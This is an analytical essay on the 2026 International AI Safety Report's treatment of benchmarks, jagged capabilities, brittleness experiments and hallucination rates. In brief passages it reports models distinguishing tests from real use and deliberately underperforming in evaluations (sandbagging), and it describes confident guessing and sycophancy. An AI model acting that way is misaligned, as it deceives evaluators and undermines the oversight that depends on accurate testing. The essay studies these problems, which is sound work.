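# How the International AI Safety Report weighs benchmark gains against real-world reliability

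## What the report is and what it says about uneven performance

The *International AI Safety Report* surveys research on general-purpose AI. Independent experts write it for governments. General-purpose AI means models and systems, such as ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task, unlike software built for one job, such as playing chess. The report covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how people might manage them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

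Throughout, that edition describes AI systems that score very high on hard tests but fail at tasks that look easy, or are less useful in ordinary work than their scores would suggest. Governments have to decide how much weight to give the scores and how much to give the shortcomings. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers can underestimate capabilities that are arriving fast or overreact to technical advances that never turn into practical applications. Policymakers who read only about embarrassing failures are likely to make the first mistake, and those who read only test scores the second.

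### Who writes it, and who checks it

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments attending asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes the reports. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers in 2026, heading a team of more than 30.

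Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel has one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the abstract by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Its members give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The writers make no specific policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any one contributor or government. The report therefore contains the writing team's conclusions after hearing objections from government nominees and other reviewers, rather than statements that governments have signed.

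The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Companies also supply much of the evidence, because developers test their own models and publish the scores. The report puts an asterisk next to a reference number if a for-profit AI company published the work or if more than half of its authors belong to such a company.

The asterisk indicates who is behind a result, not how good the result is. In section 1.2, on current capabilities, the report puts asterisks on its sources for scores above 90% on undergraduate-level exams and above 80% on graduate-level science questions, but also on its source for the finding that irrelevant information in a maths problem can sharply lower a model's accuracy. A missing asterisk is weak evidence of independence, because the report does not apply the rule evenly. The paper on AlphaFold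 3, a system that predicts the structure of biological molecules, has no asterisk, though its authors come from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

### Editions, and how old the evidence is

An interim report came out in May 2024, shortly before a second AI summit in Seoul, and the first full report followed in January 2025. By that autumn the writers had decided that yearly reports were too slow, so Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced a shorter format, the Key Update, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to give policymakers evidence between editions. The first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, and the second, on risk management and technical safeguards, on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second full report came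 out on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

Nothing newer in the series seems to have appeared since. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *First key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still counts two Key Updates. Readers could easily mistake a July 2026 UN document for a new edition. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel is a separate body with a wider remit that includes human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio and colleagues limited their own 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of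 AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered.

Both bodies start from the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about a new technology takes time to collect. A government that acts early may rely on weak evidence and entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

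The 2026 edition of the report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so "current" in it means late 2025. One trend it cites is that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles about every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year. The report's statements about what systems cannot do are therefore the most likely to be out of date. Its explanations of why a test can mislead should stay accurate for longer.

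### What the terms mean

The report's glossary defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. It defines a capability as a task that a system can perform, together with how competently it performs it, in specific conditions. Because capabilities are tied to specific conditions, a high score in a laboratory does not necessarily show that a system can perform as well in a hospital or a software company.

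The glossary defines reliability as a system consistently performing its intended function under the conditions its developers designed it for. In section 2.2.1, on reliability, Bengio and colleagues define it more loosely as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Suppose a model misreads a photograph because the lighting is unusual. Under the glossary definition, one could argue that this isn't a reliability failure because nobody designed the model for that lighting. Under the looser definition it is one, and the report lists failures on unfamiliar inputs (out-of-distribution failures) among reliability problems. The looser definition seems better for general-purpose AI, since it is hard to name the conditions such a system was designed for.

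A system can be able to do a task without doing it dependably. One that gets nine out of ten questions of some kind right is clearly able to answer such questions, but someone who asks it twenty a day will get about two wrong answers. If the wrong answers look just like the right ones, that person has to check all twenty. Depending on how long the checking takes, the system may save a lot of work or none.

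Bengio and colleagues blur this distinction themselves in one place. In the key developments at the front of the report, they write that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. (An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many-step tasks with little supervision.) This claim seems to be based on a measurement in section 1.3, where the success rate is 80%. One failure in five is a high rate for work described as reliable, and the same section acknowledges that 80% is probably too low for a system to work on its own in many professional settings.

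Two more terms, "jagged" and "evaluation gap", are not in the glossary, so their meaning has to come from the main text. Capabilities are jagged when a system does well at some difficult tasks but fails at other, simpler ones. In 2025, for example, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still often did badly at counting the objects in a picture. "Simpler" here means simpler for a person, which is why jaggedness causes so much trouble. An examiner can assume that a person who solves olympiad problems can also count, but has to test an AI system on both because its success at the harder task is poor evidence that it will succeed at the easier one.

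The evaluation gap is the mismatch between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. In its executive summary, the International AI Safety Report says that test performance does not reliably predict usefulness or risk, without saying whether tests overstate or understate them. The start of chapter 1 makes a stronger claim, that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Tests can also understate risk. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the report warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. It would therefore be a mistake to discount every test result by a standard amount, since the same score can overstate how much a system will help an office and understate how much harm it could do.

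Jaggedness, unreliability and the evaluation gap often occur together, but a system can have one without the others. A model that miscounts the same picture in the same way every time is jagged but consistent. A model that gives different answers to the same question is inconsistent, even if it does no worse on easy questions than on hard ones. A coding agent may repeatedly pass every automated check on a benchmark and still produce code that needs cleaning up before a real project can use it.

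### Where the report deals with it

Five sections of the report bear on the subject. Section 1.2 covers current capabilities and limitations and contains most of the discussion of benchmarks. Section 1.3 looks ahead to 2030, and in it Bengio and colleagues point out that even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would leave the real-world effects highly uncertain. In section 2.2.1 they treat unreliability as a source of harm. They sort the failures into false statements, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools by agents, and breakdowns between several agents working together. They conclude that known methods lower failure rates, but that no combination of them makes systems reliable enough for critical uses.

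Section 2.3.1 covers the labour market, where weak reliability should make AI's effects on jobs slow or uneven. Section 3.1 covers the scientific and institutional obstacles to managing risk, including the evaluation gap and developers' poor understanding of how their own models work.

### The list of what AI can and cannot do

Table 1.4, in section 1.2, is the most compact statement of the report's view. It has two lists of five items each, under headings that begin "Most experts agree". Most of the items in each list have a counterpart in the other.

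| General-purpose AI can | General-purpose AI cannot |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently in many languages | Perform as well in languages with a much smaller digital presence as in English |
| Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Carry out projects of several days independently |
| Solve well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level | Solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning |
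| Contribute to research, for example with literature reviews and data analysis | Produce text free of false statements with very high reliability |
| Create highly realistic images and short video clips | Do useful physical work through robots, such as housework |

"Most experts agree" is best read as the writers' own judgement of where opinion stood after the review, since they report no poll in section 1.2 and give no references in the table. That judgement has some value given who the reviewers were, but it is a different kind of evidence from a poll.

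The report's qualifiers limit its claims about both what AI systems can do and what they cannot. The coding tasks it says they can do are narrow and well-defined, and the maths problems are exam-style, so these claims cover the sort of work that fits neatly into a test. Three of the five things it says they cannot do are matters of degree. Systems do produce true statements and work in less common languages, but according to the report, they don't produce true statements with very high reliability or work as well in those languages as in English. The report also says that agents cannot carry out long projects independently, which leaves open that they can contribute to one.

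This affects what it would take to prove an item wrong. The item about novel insight is close to a claim of inability, so a few clear counterexamples would refute it. Refuting the item about false statements would require measuring the error rate over many answers and deciding what "very high" means, because the report gives no number. The report also gives no success rate for the multi-day projects, so an agent that finished half of such projects unaided would refute the item on one reading and confirm it on another.

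Bengio and colleagues also give more support for some items than for others. Section 1.2 covers four limitations: unreliability, long-term planning, robotics, and languages and cultures. Some of the clearest numbers concern languages and cultures. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. An evaluation across 83 languages found substantially lower performance in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with few digital resources. They report that the best robotic systems can take an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and carry out a series of steps in an unfamiliar room under controlled conditions, but still cope badly with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

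The fifth item, on novel insight in maths and science, has no such passage. The nearest evidence is in a technical supplement to section 1.3, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI. The best systems scored under 2% when it appeared in 2024. By the time of the report, OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached about 25%, and recent models had some success even on the hardest tier, whose problems can take top mathematicians hours or days. The score is still low, but these results fit poorly with an unqualified "cannot", and this limitation had the least support of the five when the report came out.

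## Test scores: what the report accepts and what it discounts

The International AI Safety Report bases much of its case for AI's strengths on four test results. Two come from multiple-choice exams whose questions anyone can download, and the other two from mathematics problems that are much harder to prepare for.

| Test | What it asks | Best result in the 2026 edition | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
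| MMLU | Exam questions in undergraduate subjects, from chemistry to law | Over 90% | Multiple choice |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions that a web search does not easily answer | Over 80% | Multiple choice |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Six new problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians | Five of six | Written proof |
| FrontierMath | Original problems, from olympiad level to research level | About 25% (GPT-5) | A definite answer, such as a number |

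The International AI Safety Report concludes from results like these that leading systems perform at or above the level of human experts on standardised tests in a growing range of well-defined subjects. The four tests measure how well a system answers questions. They don't measure whether it can decide which questions are worth asking or notice when a result looks wrong, which a chemist also has to do.

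The FrontierMath score is harder to interpret than the others because the problems differ so much in difficulty. About a quarter are at olympiad level, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research problems. A system could score 25% by solving only the easiest group. Models have occasionally solved research problems, so their scores don't come entirely from that group, but the overall percentage isn't broken down by difficulty.

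Scores also depend on the set-up. The olympiad results came from Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use, both specialised for mathematics. On GPQA, the same model can score substantially higher if it uses more computing power before answering, so people who use a cheaper or faster version may get worse answers than the published score suggests. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples, which makes it difficult to prove that a system cannot do something.

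### Scores that are too high

Developers collect training data from across the internet, which also contains the questions and answers of many benchmarks. A model that has trained on a question may have memorised the answer, in which case a correct response is no evidence that it could answer a new question. This problem is called data contamination, and most developers neither track nor disclose it.

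Contamination does inflate test scores, but the size of the effect varies. Among the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, added test material to training data and found that it inflated translation scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but many of the leading ones did about as well on both sets. This suggests that contamination may be a smaller problem for the best models than for weaker ones, at least in school arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how many points contamination adds to MMLU or GPQA scores.

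Contamination can't explain the olympiad results, because the contest uses new problems every year. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which also reduces the risk of contamination, though less so for OpenAI's models. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to most of its problems and solutions, although Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has said that OpenAI agreed not to train on them.

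Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness, because a model can pick the right option without knowing why it is right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random from four options. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 80% means it knows about 73% of the answers, and guessing adds only about seven points. But if the model can always rule out two wrong options, perhaps because they are oddly worded, it guesses correctly half the time, and a score of 80% means it knows only 60% of the answers.

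On this problem, Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. Social scientists often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as trust, so they have to ask whether a questionnaire captures what they want to know. The designers of an AI test should likewise ask whether it measures scientific reasoning or skill at multiple choice. The paper argues for a way of designing tests, so it is weak evidence about how many points models gain from shortcuts. The olympiad is again the least exposed of the four tests to this problem, since it requires a full proof.

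### Scores that are right but uninformative

Even a score free of contamination and shortcuts measures only what the test covers. Bengio and colleagues describe *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, which did not cover this behaviour, were similar to those of the more dependable versions.

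Better coverage is hard to achieve for general-purpose AI because developers deliberately leave its range of uses open. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that less than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with a system, and less than 10% considered the wider context. They add that developers of fixed benchmarks expect these tests to lose much of their usefulness within months. For example, once the best models all score over 90%, their scores barely distinguish them.

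Automatic grading costs little to run and is consistent, but it further limits what test scores measure, because it covers only what a program can check. Rein (2025), in *Research Update* for the AI testing organisation METR, found that an AI agent could produce working code that still needed significant human effort before a real project could use it. The problems were in documentation, formatting and general quality, which the automatic tests did not grade. Newer benchmarks built from paid work are partly an attempt to deal with this.

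Bengio and colleagues also give an uncited example of their own: a model's 90% score on a programming benchmark does not imply that it can build functional software applications. The reasoning is sound, because many benchmark tasks are short and separate, whereas the parts of an application have to work together. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get 20 parts in a row right only about 12% of the time. Agents correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure should be higher. Tests of long tasks measure it more directly.

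The example is misleading, though, as a description of what models could do in late 2025. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that leading systems produce functional software from simple prompts. Rein's study, the nearest evidence they cite, was also about code that worked. It supports the narrower conclusion that a high score does not show that a project can use the code without someone tidying it first.

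### Why the difference matters

Contamination and shortcuts inflate a score, so the model would do worse on new or better-designed questions about the same subject. Narrow coverage and automatic grading can make even an accurate score a poor guide to usefulness. Bengio and colleagues discuss all four problems under the evaluation gap, but governments should respond to them differently.

A government worried about misuse can be somewhat less concerned if a score turns out to be false, because the model is less capable than it seemed. That reassurance doesn't apply if the score is accurate but uninformative about real-world reliability, because code that a company would reject as badly documented may still work well enough for a criminal. Scores can also be too low. Researchers have observed models underperforming during evaluations, which they call sandbagging.

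The remedies also differ. New or secret questions deal with contamination, and requiring full answers removes most of the shortcuts. Neither would have exposed the warm models' errors, because the benchmarks were testing something else. Finding those errors requires studying how people use the system.

This is Weidinger and colleagues' main concern. They want a science of evaluation that borrows from fields such as medicine, where companies test products before release and regulators monitor them afterwards. For instance, a US database of side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. An AI developer could similarly compare benchmark scores with records of use. If users often misapplied code that worked, the developer could start testing whether people understand the code as well as whether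 it runs.

Weidinger and colleagues also want researchers to keep revising what they measure, as car regulators did when they broadened their idea of car safety to include pedestrians and cyclists. They want well-funded institutions to do this work. A single run of HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones. Long studies of real users would presumably cost more.

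Their diagnosis is convincing, and Bengio and colleagues cite it when they call for tests that better predict real-world performance. But the paper is a proposal and contains no experiment showing that tests designed this way predict real-world performance better than existing ones. We therefore don't yet know how much of the evaluation gap they would close.

### What happened to the scores, and to mathematics

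The 2026 edition's chart of leading scores ends in November 2025. By late 2026, models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the figures in the table above are best read as a record of past performance. The forecasts are also out of date. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that models would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Within a year of the report's cut-off, AI was helping to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

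In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, which was joint work with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. He also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

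The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed all the steps.

The International AI Safety Report's Table 1.4 lists "maths and science problems that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the things AI cannot solve. That is no longer true of mathematics. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a proof surely required novel insight. An argument of 17 million lines also involves heavy compositional reasoning.

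The objection that Alpöge supplied the insight is a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof, but the proof still counts against the claim that AI cannot solve such problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He also says that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. The item in Table 1.4 doesn't require the AI to work alone, since the word "independently" appears only in the item about projects of several days.

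### Whether the proofs bear on reliability

The proofs are much weaker evidence about reliability. Reliability depends on how often a system succeeds, and a published proof is a single success that may follow any number of failures. In mathematics, those failures waste little more than time and computing power, because a checker can reject them.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 attempts. A researcher with a perfect checker can run all 300 and keep any proof that works. Someone who asks the same model once, without a checker, will get a wrong answer 99% of the time and may not be able to tell.

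The Riemann proof shows that AI and a strict checker can together produce an extremely long chain of reasoning without an invalid step. That matters for reliability in any field where checking is exact and easy, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. But people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

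The checker also did not make the proof readable. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rein found a milder form of this problem in ordinary software, where the code passed its tests but other people could not readily use it. Most medical advice, legal drafting and business planning has no equivalent of Lean, so a person still has to read the output and judge whether it is right.

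## Experiments on brittleness: small changes, unfamiliar inputs and false statements

Anyone checking an AI system's answers needs some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong. In several studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers look for patterns in the errors by changing one thing about a task that a model does well and measuring how much worse it does. If a small or irrelevant change causes a large drop in performance, they call the model brittle.

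A model may score badly on an ordinary test just because the test is hard. If a study finds that the model does well on one version of a test and badly on another that is no harder for a person, difficulty can't be the reason. How convincing the study is depends on whether the researchers changed only one thing and whether the task stayed as easy as before.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

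GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates whose names and numbers can vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, plus a few from OpenAI such as GPT-4o and o1-preview.

One of the paper's experiments adds a sentence to math problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't matter, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview.

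Showing the models how to solve the problem often didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues preceded the question with eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, so that only the numbers and the irrelevant sentence were new. Some models improved a lot, but others did no better.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models match each problem to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning about it. This is a plausible explanation for the kiwi error, because in most schoolbook problems a remark about some of the fruit is needed to find the answer. But the error may not set models apart from people. A child who has learned that every number in a word problem has a purpose might also subtract five, and the paper gives no results from children.

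Chance alone could explain another of their findings. When they changed only names and numbers, one model's best score on the 50 sets of 100 problems was more than 12 points above its worst, and another's was about 15 points above. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The gaps do show that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another, but not that it is more erratic than its average score implies.

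The arithmetic results are probably the most outdated evidence in this group. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A year later, AI systems were solving olympiad problems, so it is hard to maintain that language models cannot reason logically. Newer models could still trip over irrelevant sentences, since their capabilities are uneven. But the 65% drop was measured on a small model from 2024, so it is not a fair description of the systems people use now.

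### Counting in altered pictures

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with images in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They gave a puma a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and took single pieces off chessboards, then asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. They tested five leading models of early 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. Their average accuracy on the altered images was 17%.

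Even that average overstates the models' ability, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. The models scored 51% on it, about what random guessing would give. The other six tasks all involve counting, and the average score on them was about 11%, with a score of 2% for counting animal legs.

About three-quarters of the answers matched the usual number, such as four legs for a puma. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, which made the subject harder to recognise, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. They also found that a simple classifier could read the correct count from the output of the image-processing component 95% of the time. So the models apparently had the right information, but what they had learned about pumas overrode it. Telling them to double-check made little difference. The same bias made the test images harder to produce,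 because Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five.

Bengio and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models do badly at "basic counting of objects in a scene", but it doesn't quite show that. The models gave perfect answers about unaltered pictures, though they may have been recalling the numbers rather than counting. Earlier work that Vo and colleagues mention is better evidence, since models in that work counted objects correctly in only 20% to 48% of cases on two collections of ordinary images. The altered pictures show that a model may report what is usually there instead of what is there, which is a more specific and arguably more worrying problem.

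People also miss some of the changes. Under time pressure, human participants scored between about 45% and 96%, still far better than the models did.

This weakness persisted in at least one later generation of models. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, and researchers were still trying to diagnose it in May 2026, when *CounterCount* (2026) appeared. Training seems to help, since models built specifically to count averaged 36%. Software for cropping and zooming improved o4-mini's score by only two points, partly because the model used it on just 30% of the questions.

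### Everyday knowledge in other cultures

The figures of 79% for questions about American culture and 12% for Ethiopian culture come from *BLEnD*, by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). They wrote 500 question templates about daily life, such as what snack is common among preschool children, and asked people from 16 countries and regions to answer them. They then asked 16 models the same questions and marked an answer correct if it matched one that the local people had given.

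The models answered the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the difference that Bengio and colleagues present as cultural is also one of language. Myung and colleagues found that for cultures whose languages have few digital resources, models did better in English than in the local language. Some of the 67-point gap is therefore due to the models' poor Amharic rather than ignorance of Ethiopian life.

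Comparing North and South Korea better isolates the effect of culture, because both countries speak Korean. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored almost 32 points lower on North Korean culture than on South Korean culture. The gap between Spain and Mexico, which also share a language, was only about four points. Culture clearly affects scores even when the language is the same, but the North Korean figure is less certain than the others because Myung and colleagues had few North Koreans to draw on.

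The cause matters less to someone in Addis Ababa using a chatbot in Amharic than to a developer or government deciding what to fix. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on North Korean questions even though GPT-4 was the stronger model overall. That suggests the gaps reflect what developers put into the training data, and that developers could narrow them. The models are from 2024, so the percentages don't reflect any progress since then.

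### What this implies about unfamiliar tasks

Bengio and colleagues list failure on unfamiliar inputs, or "out-of-distribution failure", as a reliability problem. The kiwis, the pumas and the Ethiopian questions don't necessarily mean that AI systems fail at everything new.

The studies don't support such a broad claim. Mirzadeh et al. and Vo et al. chose changes they expected to cause trouble, so their results show that certain failures exist but not how often people will encounter them. Models also solve most of the olympiad's new problems. Outsiders often can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model, because developers keep their training data largely secret.

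The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that models may be most likely to fail when a case closely resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail that matters. The kiwi answer would be right if Oliver had thrown away five kiwis, and four legs would be right for almost any puma. In both cases the model gave the correct answer to a more common question. A patient with textbook symptoms and one unusual test result could pose the same problem, but this is an inference from arithmetic and pictures, so it needs testing in medicine before anyone relies on it. The Ethiopian questions are different, because the models seem simply to have lacked the knowledge to answer them.

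### False statements and the decision to guess

Models sometimes make up an answer instead of saying they don't know. To show how common this is, Bengio and colleagues use a chart that plots models' scores on a test of factual recall against their release dates. The original test, SimpleQA, came from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and had 4,326 short questions, on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. Some of its reference answers were wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, which the chart uses. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models have become better at recalling facts but that even the leading ones still give confident wrong answers at significant rates.

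SimpleQA Verified tests models without a search engine or other tools, so a chatbot that looks things up may do better. More generally, judging honesty by the share of correct answers is a problem because false answers and admissions of ignorance both count as failures, although false answers can do far more harm.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, separated the two. Their test, which they built at the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get fully right:

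hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The published results make it possible to work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model, November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

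GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it was also far more likely to guess when it couldn't answer correctly. Haiku's answers were still no more trustworthy. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 56% of GPT-5's and about 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku gave fewer false answers because it answered fewer questions. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, but users also need to know how likely a given answer is to be false.

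A stronger model may guess more because training and testing reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On most tests, a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Under that rule a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing beats declining only if the model is more likely than not to be right. A developer who tunes a model for the first kind of test can make it both more knowledgeable and more prone to bluffing. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think that adding separate tests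 for hallucination won't remove the incentive.

In late 2026, leading models still differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that the hallucination rate on its test was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about 24 false answers.

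A rate of 4% means at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions on this test, however little the model knows. That is some evidence against the International AI Safety Report's statement that AI cannot produce text free of false statements with very high reliability, but it doesn't refute it, because answering short questions with the option to decline is easier than writing a ten-page briefing with hundreds of factual claims. Leading models also differ so much that a single statement about what "AI" can do is now a poor guide to any one of them.

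### Equal scores, unequal reliability

The study of models trained to sound warm, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a 2025 preprint, has since appeared in *Nature*. Unlike the experiments on kiwis and pumas, it changed the model and kept the questions the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer and told it to keep the facts unchanged. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

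The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compared original models with versions trained to be warm, using questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In one of the paper's examples, most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, whereas a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

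The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

These figures are lower than the increase of 10 to 30 points that Bengio and colleagues quote. That range comes from the paper's abstract, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, and none of the four tasks reached 10 when averaged over the models. The higher numbers seem to describe particular models and conditions. The average increase is still large, because it raised the original error rates by about 60%.

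Despite this, the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Someone choosing between the two versions by their benchmark scores would usually have had no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

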